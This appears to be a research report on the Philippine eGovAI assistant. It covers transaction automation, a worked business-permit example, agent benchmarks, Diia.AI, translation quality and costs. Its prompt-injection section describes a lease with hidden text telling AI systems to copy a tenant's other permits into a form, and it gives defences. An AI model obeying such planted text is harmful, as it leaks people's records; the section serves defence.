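It is unclear how much of a transaction eGovAI's September features automate. This matters because a wrong filing, unlike a wrong answer, can reach a government office before the user has checked it. But the steps an agent must get right to carry out a transaction are well known, and a similar assistant in Ukraine already issues a few documents.

### Degrees of automation

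| Degree | What the software does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Finds the service and opens or links to the form | Fills in the form, submits it and pays |
| Filling in | Copies known details into the form | Corrects and completes the form, submits it and pays |
| Submitting | Sends the form to the agency once the user approves it | Pays and answers any follow-up questions |
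| Paying | Starts the payment | Approves the amount |

The first version of eGovAI gave directions. Its Document Extractor could have helped users fill in forms, but *Your All-in-One Government AI Platform*, eGovPH's web page for the tools, doesn't say that the extractor could put the extracted text into an application.

The June 2026 plan was also mostly about information. GovInsider's summary went further than the official announcement, in which DICT and Google Cloud said only that people could ask about procedures and get an immediate explanation. They did not mention filing or paying on anyone's behalf. The claim at the September launch was bolder but less specific.

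Automating a transaction doesn't require a language model. *Here's How You Can Renew Your Driver's License Online*, from When In Manila, describes a process in which drivers complete a five-hour education programme and pay online, and the system then generates an electronic licence that they can view in eGovPH. A language model would let drivers ask for a renewal in their own words, which may help people who get lost in menus, but the rest of the process already works through buttons.

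### Renewing a business permit

A business permit is a harder test because it involves several offices and being late costs money. In Manolo Fortich, a town in the southern Philippines, owners who don't renew between 1 and 20 January face penalties, interest and surcharges, according to the Municipality of Manolo Fortich's *BUSINESS PERMIT AND LICENSING OFFICE*. An agent that stops working on 19 January can therefore cost the owner money even if every figure it entered was correct.

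The eGovPH app includes eLGU, a platform that local governments use for permits and other services. In January 2024, DILG Calabarzon (2024), a regional office of the interior department, reported a plan to bring eLGU to 240 more local governments that year.

Mandaue City, in Cebu, has its own online system, iBPLS, and *RENEWAL OF A BUSINESS* sets out the city's 2026 procedure. Suppose the food stall from the earlier example is in Mandaue and the city has connected iBPLS to an AI agent. This example only illustrates how an agent could work, since there is no public evidence that eGovAI can work this way.

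The owner types, "Renew my permit, same as last year." The model has to identify this as a business permit and choose the right tool from the list the developers gave it. It also has to detect that "same as last year" is ambiguous. The owner probably means the same stall selling the same food, but their sales may have changed.

Ordinary software should do the identity check without the model. It compares the login with the National ID and can ask for another selfie. DICT's E-Verify service already processes 1,000 to 2,000 identity checks a minute, according to BitPinas. Before opening any records, the agent would also need a check that the person may act for the business. Mandaue does something similar when someone other than the owner collects a permit, asking for a power of attorney or a company secretary's certificate.

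To fetch last year's record, the model generates a tool call, which might look like `find_business(tax_year=2025)`. The call contains no name or ID number. The software adds those from the login, so the model cannot request another person's record by mistake. The city's system then returns the stored data, much as it does when an owner clicks on an existing business in the online form. If the owner has two stalls, the model should prompt the owner to choose which one to renew.

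The agent can now fill in the form. Mandaue asks for the tax year, the payment schedule, a code for each line of business and the previous year's gross sales for each line. The model is most useful for the codes, because it can suggest matching entries from the official list when the owner says "barbecue and soft drinks". Ordinary software then checks that the codes exist.

The sales figure is the easiest to get wrong because the one on last year's form is out of date. A model that takes "same as last year" literally will copy that figure, and a town that taxes gross sales, as Manolo Fortich does, will then charge the wrong amount. The agent has to ask the owner for the new figure or read it from a new tax return.

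The owner also uploads documents, including a barangay clearance, a lease or proof of ownership, the business registration and a sworn declaration of sales. Ordinary software can check that the files are PDFs or JPGs no larger than 10 megabytes, while the model can check whether the file labelled "lease" is a lease and whether it has expired.

The app shows the owner the completed form before sending anything to the city. This screen should display the exact data to be sent, because a summary written by the model could be right even if the form is wrong. Once the owner approves, ordinary software locks the form and submits it with a unique number. If the connection drops and the software submits the form again, the city's system can use that number to recognise the duplicate.

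The city decides whether the owner gets the permit. Its staff check the details and documents, and then the regulatory offices have to endorse the application. This may take longer than anyone will keep a chat open, so ordinary software has to track the application and notify the owner of any changes. The model can explain a request for a missing document, but it is not involved in the decision.

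In Mandaue, the owner pays only after this review, once the city has calculated the tax and emailed a Tax Order of Payment. The owner cannot approve the amount on the day of filing because the city hasn't calculated it yet, so the agent has to ask for approval a second time. Ordinary software should take the amount and the payee directly from the tax order and pass them to the bank or mobile wallet, so that a language model never has to retype an account number.

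Finally, the payment system issues a receipt, and the model can list the stall owner's next steps. The owner must still visit the licensing office, however well the agent works, because Mandaue requires owners to bring paper copies there, with a notarised declaration of sales, a fire safety certificate, a sanitary permit and an environmental clearance. NoypiGeeks reports that eGovPH has a tool for signing documents electronically, but an electronic signature alone does not notarise the declaration.

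Other towns have different processes. The Municipality of Lezo's *Apply/Renew Business* has its own portal and list of documents to scan before starting, so an agent that works in Mandaue would need new connections and tests there.

### How small errors add up

The agent's part of this renewal has eight steps: understanding the request, identifying the owner, fetching the record, filling in the form, attaching the documents, submitting, paying and delivering the receipt. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is

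0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

So about 15 of every 100 renewals would go wrong at some step, even though each step looks reliable by itself. To get 95 of 100 right, each step would have to succeed about 99.4 percent of the time.

In practice, failures at different steps are rarely independent. A town's badly kept records, for example, may cause failures at several steps of the same renewal. The share of renewals that succeed could range from 84 percent, if no renewal had more than one failure, to 98 percent, if all the failures fell on the same renewals. The independent case is close to the bottom of this range, and a developer who measures only the separate steps can't tell where in it the whole service falls.

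Validation improves these odds. Ordinary software checks each result and rejects any that breaks a rule, such as one with an empty field or a business code that doesn't exist. Suppose these checks catch three quarters of the failures and the agent retries each of those once, with the same 98 percent chance of success. Each step would then succeed about 99.5 percent of the time, and all eight would succeed about 96 percent of the time.

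Most of the remaining errors look valid. If the owner sold ₱850,000 worth of food and the form has ₱580,000, the number passes any format check. A comparison with the uploaded tax return could catch the error.

Confirmation also gives the owner a chance to catch an error. This works best when the screen highlights the few entries that have changed since last year, because people tend to skim a long form and press the button. It works badly for entries the owner can't judge, such as a business code. It doesn't help with anything that goes wrong afterwards, such as a payment that leaves the owner's account but never appears in the city's records.

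Errors are just as likely when a step can be undone, but they are easier to fix. If the owner can withdraw an application before staff start work on it, correcting a wrong sales figure takes a few minutes. After payment, the city may have to recalculate the tax and arrange a refund. An agent should therefore leave the steps that are hard to reverse until last and ask for approval immediately before each one. It should also check whether a payment has gone through before trying again, or the owner may pay twice.

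These safeguards take time, and using an agent that asks for approval at every step is no quicker than filling in a form. One check is probably enough for a low-risk task such as looking up a clinic's opening hours, but a tax declaration should have more checks, regardless of who is legally responsible for errors in it.

### How well agents do in tests

The best-known test of this kind of work is τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an AI agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written rules and use tools to read or change a database.

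*CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes the set-up:

| | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Customers in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Other records | 50 products and 1,000 orders | 300 flights and 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change records | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes a task only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages include all the information the customer needed. An agent that cancels the right order but also changes the wrong address fails. This is a good standard for permits, where a nearly correct application is still incorrect. However, the database check can miss an agent that acted without asking and happened to get the right result.

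τ-bench also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, the measure called pass^*k* estimates the chance that it would succeed *k* times in a row:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has a pass^4 of 126/210, or 0.6. A city needs this kind of consistency because thousands of owners will ask for much the same thing every January.

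When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, an agent using GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was below 25 percent. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how an agent built today would perform. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is still worth measuring, because an average success rate doesn't show it.

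*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, broken rules, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests as typical failures. In a permit system, an unfinished transaction may be the worst failure if the owner believes the agent finished it.

One weakness of these tests is that the language models simulating customers tend to be too cooperative, a problem that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". Real people leave out facts, change their minds and get annoyed. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. τ-trait, a newer test that *CAST* also uses, tries to fix part of this by giving the simulated customers different personalities and adding telephone and telehealth services.

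*VitaBench* (2025), another test of agents on everyday services, had two people review 100 conversations. They gave the simulated user an average of 9.48 out of 10 for sticking to the facts it had received. When the agent asked for something outside those facts, the simulated user answered "I don't know". This makes the test fair, but a real stall owner who can't remember last year's sales may well guess. The AI grader in *VitaBench* judged 95 percent of tasks correctly, so a difference of a point or two between agents means little.

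*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, tests its customer-service agents with simulated conversations. Nubank compares these with real conversations, uses the simulation to find improvements, and then measures the results in the live service. Several successive versions of one agent used the same model, GPT-5.2, with revised instructions and rules for using tools, which suggests that much of the work is done outside the model.

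Nubank's measures include the self-service rate, the share of customers who get help without a human. DICT could measure this too, but it should not rely on it alone, because an agent that files a wrong sales figure without human help would still raise the rate.

None of these tests involves a Philippine permit office. A shop has one database and one set of rules, while a permit can also depend on a fire inspection. Good scores on τ-bench would show that a model can follow rules and use tools, but DICT would still have to test it on the forms of the towns it serves.

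### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent that reads other people's documents is also vulnerable to **prompt injection**, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. A language model receives its developers' instructions, the user's request and the contents of any documents as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to follow as instructions.

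Suppose the stall owner uploads a lease from the landlord that contains an instruction in white text on a white background. It tells AI systems to look up the tenant's other permits and copy them into the "remarks" field. The owner can't see this text, but a model can read it in the file and may follow the instruction if it has a tool for looking up permits.

A filter on users' questions offers little protection here because the attacker is a third party, not the user or the government. GOV.UK Chat blocked 508 attempts to trick it, but those came from its own users, and it could not file anything. They are therefore weak evidence about an agent that reads uploaded files and can act on them.

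Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, which helps but doesn't always work. It is safer to limit what the model can do if it follows them. Developers can restrict the model that reads the lease to returning a few fixed items, such as the address and the end date, and give it no access to other tools. They can also restrict the tool for fetching records to this owner and this permit. If the software takes the payee from the city's tax order, text in the lease can't redirect the money.

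The confirmation screen is another defence if it shows every field, including "remarks", because an owner who sees another permit there can stop the application.

DICT has published no description of such limits in eGovAI. They would matter far more for an assistant that can submit forms than for one that only gives directions.

### Ukraine's Diia.AI

The best real-world comparison is Diia.AI, the Gemini-powered assistant for Diia, Ukraine's website and app for public services. Diia.AI launched on the website in September 2025, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, and could advise on more than 200 services, according to the Ukrainian digital ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025).

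Diia.AI provides far fewer services than it advises on. The first it provided was an income certificate. The OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) describes how a user asks for the certificate in the chat and receives it in their Diia account, with a notice by email.

On 14 May 2026, the ministry added the assistant to the mobile app with three more services. The launch announcement, *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), lists these as residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children and payment of traffic fines. The assistant generates the certificates within minutes. For a fine, it notifies the driver and provides a link for the driver to pay.

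The numbers of users are impressive, but they count different things:

| Date | Figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | More than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates | Website |
| About a week after the app launch | One million users | App |
| First month after the app launch | Three million users | App |
| June 2026 | Two million messages from more than 350,000 people | Website |

The March figures, from RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), are the most useful because they include completed services. There were about 6,000 certificates for 200,000 users, so at most about 3 percent of users can have received one. This shows that the number of users can be much larger than the number of transactions. The percentage is not a success rate, since most people may only have had a question or wanted to try the chat.

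Diia's AI assistant reached a million users within a week (razomua.media, *Million in a Week*, 2026) and three million in its first month (EconoTimes, *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*, 2026). Diia has about 24 million users, so roughly one in eight tried the assistant that month. The totals do not show how many people used it to get a certificate or pay a fine.

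The ministry reported no wrong certificates or failed requests in its two announcements, and it gave no error rate. In May it still described the assistant as an open beta test and said that it was learning. With three million users, something has probably gone wrong. Even a small share of failed requests could affect thousands of people without appearing in these figures.

Diia.AI also started with comparatively easy services. A residence certificate mostly repeats information already in a government register. It doesn't require the user to declare last year's sales or a fire inspector to approve the result. If the assistant misunderstands the request and produces the wrong certificate, the user can usually ignore it and ask again. For fines, which involve money, the agent provides a link and goes no further.

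This order would also make sense for eGovAI. It could start with documents that agencies can generate from their own records, then fill in forms for people to check, and leave business permits until later, much as America.gov is leaving forms until 2027.

Ukraine now wants its Diia assistant to suggest services before users ask for them. According to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026), Diia will use data in state registers, such as whether someone is a student, to identify programmes and payments they are entitled to. The ministry plans to launch the first such service by the end of 2026. Users will still decide whether to accept a suggestion, but if a register is outdated, someone entitled to a payment could never receive it.

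## Translation between Philippine languages

A food stall owner in Cebu who speaks Cebuano with customers may have to fill in a permit form in English. eGovAI's translator could help if it covers Cebuano, but eGovPH's web page for the tools doesn't name the languages they support, and DICT doesn't appear to have published a list for the September version. Outside tests suggest that Gemini translates Cebuano fairly well and Ilocano less well, but they are poor evidence on whether it would translate a deadline or a fee correctly.

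### The languages people speak

*FilBench* (Miranda, Aco et al., 2025) reports that the Philippines has more than 185 languages, spoken by about 117 million people. Filipino, the national language, is a standardised form of Tagalog, the language of Manila and the surrounding provinces. The government's language commission treats the two as separate languages, but many researchers use the names interchangeably.

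Miranda and colleagues estimate that Filipino has more than 28 million speakers in the Philippines, while *Batayan* (Montalan, Layacan and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 80 million. The lower figure probably covers people who use it as their main language, and the higher one everyone who can speak it. Cebuano, the main language of Cebu and Bohol, also has more than 28 million speakers. Ilocano, from northern Luzon, and Hiligaynon, from the Western Visayas, have several million each.

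*FilBench* estimates that Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano together cover about 61 percent of the population. A translator limited to these languages would leave out the main language of roughly 45 million people. Many of them also speak Filipino and could use the app in it, though they may not know it well enough to follow the conditions of a benefit.

Under the 1987 constitution, Filipino and English are the official languages, and regional languages are auxiliary official languages in their own regions. Government forms are usually in English. Most users would mainly need the translator to explain English text in another language and to translate their replies into English.

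Many people also mix languages within a sentence. In Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English, someone might ask, "Magkano ang penalty kapag late ang renewal?" ("How much is the penalty if the renewal is late?"). Montalan and colleagues note that some linguists consider Taglish, rather than pure Filipino, the country's real common language.

A translator has to understand this mixture and know when to keep English words. An existing Filipino test had translated the photography term "rule of thirds" word for word, and the result made no sense to native speakers, so Montalan and colleagues restored the English term. Similarly, if the sign at the town hall reads "business permit", a purely Filipino name for the permit could make the right counter harder to find.

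### How a language model translates

A language model writes a translation the way it writes any other reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and doesn't look words up in a dictionary. It chooses each token based on the original text and what it has already written. It learns to do this from text in both languages, often including pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report from AI Singapore on its models for Southeast Asian languages, describes how developers can add such pairs. They train the model on English sentences followed by their translations, and on other examples in the reverse order, so that it learns to translate in both directions. Models can also transfer some of what they learn from one language to another. Tagalog and Cebuano share vocabulary and ways of building words, so training on text in one probably helps with the other.

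A **low-resource language** is one with little digital text for a model to learn from. The number of speakers is a poor guide to this. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 30 languages and put Tagalog in the bottom third for resources, despite its roughly 80 million speakers. The paper's explanation is that the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so models are trained on less Tagalog than one would expect.

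Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality was higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The correlation between quality and the logarithm of that share was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation. English makes up about 41 percent of the archive. The gap in quality between languages is narrowing with newer models, so an old score for Ilocano probably understates how well current models translate it.

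Some languages have a second problem, which more text only partly solves. If a model's tokens don't suit a language, the model has to split words into many small pieces, so a text of the same length takes more processing. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the tokens in AI Singapore's new models produced about five times as many pieces as those in an earlier SEA-LION model. For Filipino, however, AI Singapore considers missing data the main limitation. Its large collection of extra training text had no dedicated Filipino part, although a later, smaller stage of training included Filipino examples.

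A model can get Filipino grammar wrong in many ways. Much of a verb's meaning is in syllables that speakers add before, inside or after its root. "Binayaran mo ang multa" means "You paid the fine", while "Babayaran mo ang multa" means "You will pay the fine". The verbs differ by only two letters, but a driver who reads the first instead of the second may think the fine is already paid.

*PACUTE* (2026) tests how well models understand this kind of word-building in Filipino. It encourages others to extend the test to Cebuano and Ilocano, which also have complicated verbs.

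Asking another model to check the grammar is a weak safeguard. In *M-GATE*, linguists wrote correct and incorrect sentences for models to judge, and the best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Models mostly erred by accepting incorrect ones. However, Burkert and colleagues chose the sentences that models found hardest, so the result exaggerates how often models would err on ordinary text.

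Even a grammatical translation can be hard to understand. Montalan and colleagues cite an English sentence about closed-circuit television sending "a strong signal". The machine translation used a Filipino verb for sending an object somewhere and a noun that means a signal to start. A reader could probably guess the meaning, but guessing is risky when the sentence explains who qualifies for disaster relief.

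### What speech adds

DICT's June plan included speech input, which would help people who find typing difficult. But it also adds a step that can fail, because the software has to recognise the words before it can translate them. It can either transcribe them first or use one model for both tasks.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares its own models with Gemini 3.1 Pro on recordings in 60 languages, including Filipino and Cebuano. Gemini's average error rate was 7.3 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for Alibaba's best model and 10.8 percent for its faster one.

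These averages could hide a much higher rate for Cebuano. Alibaba was also testing its own product against a competitor's, so the small difference between the top two is not very convincing. Someone calling out a question in a crowded evacuation centre would be harder to understand than someone reading into a good microphone.

A model may also accept speech in a language it can't speak. Alibaba's model accepts speech in Filipino and Cebuano, but the only Philippine language it speaks is Tagalog, so someone could ask a question in Cebuano and have to listen to the answer in Tagalog. Neither Ilocano nor Hiligaynon is listed for speech input or output.

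Numbers need particular care because people often say amounts and dates in English, and "fifteen" sounds like "fifty". An assistant should show the user what it heard before it answers, and especially before it enters a number in a form. For people who can't read, it would have to repeat the amount aloud.

### How chrF scores a translation

Researchers who want to compare many translations need a quick measure, and a common one is **chrF**. It compares short sequences of characters in the machine's translation with those in a reference translation, usually one that a person wrote. Like the CitizenQuery score, it combines precision and recall. Here *P* is the share of the machine translation's sequences that also appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that also appear in the machine translation. The formula is

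F = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

With a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50, the formula gives 1.5 / 2.9, or about 0.52. Swapping the two values raises the score to about 0.58, because recall has more weight. Omissions therefore lower the score more than additions do. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

A variant called chrF++ also compares words and pairs of words. *LaoBench* (2025), a test for the Lao language, uses it with sequences of up to six characters and up to two words.

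Scoring translations by comparing characters makes sense for Filipino because a word with the right root and the wrong prefix still gets some credit. But that credit can be far too high. "Binayaran" (paid) and "babayaran" (to be paid) share their last six letters, so a translation that confuses a paid fine with an unpaid one loses very little of its score.

A wrong date also lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the reference translation is "Renew your business permit by 20 January to avoid a penalty." A translation that differs only in saying "30 January" would score about 92 out of 100 when the metric compares sequences of one to six characters. A correct translation that used different words would score much lower. In Manolo Fortich, where the deadline is 20 January, anyone who relied on the wrong date could renew ten days late.

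The choice of measure can also change how whole models compare. Montalan and colleagues scored translations with both chrF++ and MetricX, a Google model that rates translation quality. On Filipino-to-English translation, two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Sailor2, had similar chrF++ scores of 54.3 and 53.3, but their MetricX scores were 72.0 and 20.1, where higher is better.

Ordinary software could do one of the most useful checks for a government service, which is confirming that every date, amount and phone number in the original also appears in the translation. It would have to recognise that "ika-20 ng Enero" is 20 January, but that is much easier than judging a whole sentence. The app could also show the official text next to the translation, so that a user who reads some English can compare the two.

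### Gemini on Cebuano, Ilocano and other regional languages

The most relevant scores come from *LingBench++* (2025), a paper mainly about linguistic puzzles. Its appendix gives chrF scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models at the time, on FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences.

| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 65.8 | 80.1 |
| Waray | 62.0 | 80.6 |
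| Ilocano | 56.1 | 69.0 |
| Pangasinan | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| German, for comparison | 71.5 | 72.1 |

The test used only ten sentences in each direction for each of these languages. A single translation scoring 30 instead of 70 would lower the average by about four points, so the difference between Cebuano and Waray may be due to chance. The larger gap between Cebuano and Ilocano is more believable, especially since the paper's ranking of languages by available resources puts Cebuano two classes higher.

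For all four Philippine languages, Gemini scored higher when translating into English than from English. The two columns are not strictly comparable because chrF behaves differently across languages, but the pattern holds for most of the languages in the test. It suggests that Gemini understands Ilocano better than it writes it. If so, eGovAI could understand an Ilocano speaker's question but still explain the answer clumsily or incorrectly.

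Surprisingly, translations into English scored higher from Cebuano and Waray than from German. The sentences may have been easy, or the model may have seen some of them in training, because the test, FLORES-200, has been public since 2022. Neither easy sentences nor earlier exposure to them would help the model much in translating a tax form. The test doesn't include Hiligaynon.

Google's newer models are probably better, but larger tests of Gemini on Ilocano are hard to find.

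### Larger tests of Filipino

Researchers have tested Filipino more thoroughly than the regional languages, though often without Gemini. *FilBench* tested 27 models on tasks in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano, including sorting news articles and answering questions about Filipino culture. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at about 72 out of 100, and no Gemini model was in the top ten.

Translation scores were by far the lowest. GPT-4o scored 46.5 and the average model 17.0, compared with an average of 85.8 on tasks such as classifying text and finding names. Scores were measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on how many words a translation shares, in the same order, with a reference translation, so good translations that are worded differently score lower.

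The low scores still reflect real failures. Three native speakers translated a sample of the same material and scored about 78 against the references, far above any model. Miranda and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's failures. In 47, the model kept writing long after it should have stopped. In 34, it didn't follow the instructions, for example by using the wrong language, and in 19 it made something up.

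Mistakes by another model, SEA-LION v3, illustrate the problem. It turned "Tom winked at Mary" into a sentence that was not in Filipino. When it translated a remark about a book that becomes harder to understand the more you read it, it added that something becomes "delikado" (dangerous). A user would notice the first mistake at once. The second is worse because it reads like a normal sentence, and someone who needs a translation can't easily check it against the original.

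Giving the models one example of a good translation generally improved their scores. DICT's developers could easily do this by adding a few well-translated government sentences to the model's instructions. *FilBench* doesn't show how well this would work for translation into Cebuano, because it tests Cebuano translation only into English.

*Batayan* is smaller, with eight tasks and 3,800 test items, but more care went into its language. Native speakers rewrote much of the material so that it sounded natural. The eight models in the first round were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The best chrF++ score was 57.8 for translation into Filipino and 67.5 for translation into English, so these models also translated from Filipino better than into it.

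*Batayan* is the Filipino part of *SEA-HELM* (2025), a broader set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Filipino does fairly well by regional standards. In September 2026, AI Singapore's larger new model scored 71.0 on the Filipino part of an updated version, close to its 73.1 for Indonesian and well above its 31.4 for Burmese. But Filipino is the only Philippine language in *SEA-HELM*, so a company could report a good "Philippine" result without testing Cebuano or Ilocano.

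Training for translation can matter more than model size. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Google's open Gemma models that Google trained for translation. The figures below are MetricX scores for English to Filipino, where lower is better.

| Model size | Ordinary Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 5.22 | 4.20 |
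| 12 billion | 4.03 | 3.17 |
| 27 billion | 3.62 | 2.98 |

The medium-sized translation model did better than the largest ordinary one, but even the best Filipino score was much worse than the same model's 1.19 for German. Gemma is a separate family from Gemini, so these scores do not measure eGovAI. They do suggest that DICT could get better translations from a specialised model than from a general assistant.

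The assistant could also reason less reliably in Filipino, even if it translates well. For *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) translated a well-known test of truthfulness into Filipino and gave it to seven commercial models. The models chose the true answer less often in Filipino than in English, although OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still did well in Filipino.

Developers face a difficult choice between having the assistant work directly in the user's language and having it translate the question into English, find the answer in official documents and translate it back. The second method uses the model's strongest language, but a mistake in translating the question can lead the assistant to the wrong document. If "renewal" becomes "application", for example, the user may get instructions for the wrong procedure, even if the answer is translated back accurately.

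### iTANONG and emergency calls

Two other Philippine government projects use AI to process language, and both have published more about which languages they cover. The first is iTANONG, an assistant from the Department of Science and Technology's Advanced Science and Technology Institute (DOST-ASTI). According to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*, people can use it to query government databases in English, Filipino or Taglish.

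iTANONG is not a translator. It lets someone ask for information in ordinary language without knowing how to write a database query. A misunderstood word can still do harm, because the program may return an accurate number for the wrong year or province. The institute designed it to run on an agency's own computers, and accuracy figures do not seem to be public.

At a hearing on the 2024 budget, the institute's director, Franz de Leon, described a plan for a local version of ChatGPT that would understand English, Tagalog and a mixture of both, and could later add other local languages. BitPinas' *ChatGPT Pero Local* also quotes a sceptical social media user who pointed out that good datasets for local languages did not exist. It is unclear whether iTANONG grew out of that plan. It supports a mixture of English and Tagalog, but not yet other local languages.

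The second project, live translation for the national 911 emergency line, began in July 2026. The software, NEXiS Connect, turns a caller's speech into English or Filipino text that the operator can read during the call. It supports Spanish, Italian, German, French, Filipino and English, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Unified 911 adds real-time translation for foreign callers* (2026), and its developer, NGA 911, expects to add more.

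The company's country head spoke of language barriers being "eliminated by advanced AI". That is a big claim for a system that covers six languages, none of them Cebuano, Ilocano or Hiligaynon. The system is meant for foreigners, so the omission is not a fault in itself, but it means that a German tourist in Cebu can now get a translation while a Cebuano speaker still depends on the operator knowing the language.

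If a translated address makes no sense, an emergency operator can ask the caller again before sending an ambulance. eGovAI users have no operator to check with, so someone who reads a wrong deadline may find out only when the office charges a penalty.

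## Google's role, the money and the app's capacity

Google supplies the model behind eGovAI, while DICT has to pay for it and keep the eGovPH app running. Keeping the app running has been the bigger problem so far. In April 2026, five months before the Gemini launch, the app broke down on two days because more people were using it than its servers could handle. DICT then switched off 12 government systems that it could not afford to run.

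### What DICT and Google agreed in June

On 22 June 2026, DICT and Google Cloud, which sells computing services to organisations, announced an expanded, multi-year partnership. Some of it was already in place, but the part that matters most to eGovPH users was still only planned.

| Part of the agreement | In place in June 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents for the public | Nothing announced | Agents in government platforms that explain procedures in local languages |
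| AI tools for civil servants | Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace on sale to agencies | More than 50,000 users at first, and more than 200,000 within 18 months |
| Shared cyber defence | A working system, with security teams from 56 agencies trained to use it | 90 agencies by the end of June |

Gemini Enterprise is an app that lets staff search their organisation's records and create AI agents. In the announcement's example, a city building official asks it for all pending permit applications from one barangay. This could help eGovPH users indirectly, because filing an application quickly through an assistant saves little time if staff then take weeks to process it.

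The announcement says more than 50,000 officials "will be equipped" with the tools, although GovInsider reported that they "can access" them. The 200,000 target falls around December 2027. DICT plans to track how often staff use the tools, how satisfied staff are, and how much time and money the tools save, but it did not name accuracy as a measure.

Agencies buy these products through the eMarketplace, the government's online purchasing platform, which opened in early 2026. The budget department's procurement service owns the platform, which runs on Google Cloud. A product's listing there doesn't mean any agency has bought it. The announcement gives no price for the partnership and no minimum amount the government has to spend.

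The cyber defence system, Google Cloud Cybershield, collects security alerts from many agencies at one national centre. An attack that looks like a minor fault at one agency may be easier to recognise when five others report the same thing. In September, after reported attacks on government systems, DICT and the government's cybercrime centre told agencies to assess their risks and take protective measures within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, CICC order 24-hour cyber checks after attacks on gov’t websites* (2026). It is unclear whether Cybershield had reached 90 agencies by then or helped to detect the attacks.

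No public source directly ties the September features to this agreement. The closest link is GovInsider's report that DICT planned to put agents into its "mobile superapp and digital ID". But any organisation can buy access to Gemini at list price, so DICT's developers could have built the features without the agreement. Whether they built them under it matters mainly for money and support, since a large partner may get discounts and engineers that an ordinary customer does not.

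### What a government pays for

DICT uses Gemini without buying a copy of it. A customer normally pays Google for each token the model reads, and several times more for each token it writes.

A short question can still use many tokens, because the software sends instructions, official passages and earlier messages along with it. The model may also reason before it answers, and Google bills this hidden reasoning at the same rate as the answer. Customers can reduce the cost by storing text they send repeatedly. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price.

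At list prices, Google Cloud also charges $2.50 per 1,000 requests to search a customer's own documents, and 10 percent more for most models if the customer wants requests processed in a particular region. Google sells reserved capacity to large customers and offers volume discounts. Its free tier for developers is a poor choice for a government service because Google uses those developers' content to improve its products.

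Besides Google's bill for the AI, the government has to pay for servers for the app, programmers to connect it to agencies, staff to keep the documents up to date and people to deal with complaints. It would have most of these costs even if Gemini were free.

### An illustration of the yearly cost

DICT's contract price is not public, so the following calculation uses list prices to illustrate the scale of the cost. It is not an estimate of DICT's actual bill.

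In July 2026, eGovAI had more than 10 million users and 200 million transactions, according to GMA News' *DICT seeks P2.7B budget for e-government push in 2027*. The transactions include identity checks and document scans as well as translations and legal questions, and they built up over an unknown period. Still, they suggest a round number to start from. Suppose that:

- 10 million people each ask 20 questions a year, or 200 million questions in total
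- the model reads 3,000 tokens for each question, including instructions and official passages
- it writes 500 tokens, including any hidden reasoning
- the software searches DICT's own documents once per question, using Google's paid service.

The model then reads 600 billion tokens a year and writes 100 billion. With Gemini 3.8 Flash at its January 2027 price of $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written, the cost is

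600,000 × $1.50 + 100,000 × $7.50 = $1.65 million.

The document searches add $500,000. The table converts the totals at 61.3 pesos to the dollar, the rate implied by BowerGroupAsia's *Philippines Unveils People-Centered Budget for 2027*.

| Model | Model cost | With document search | In pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.43 million | $0.93 million | ₱57 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.65 million | $2.15 million | ₱132 million |
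| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.30 million | $3.80 million | ₱233 million |

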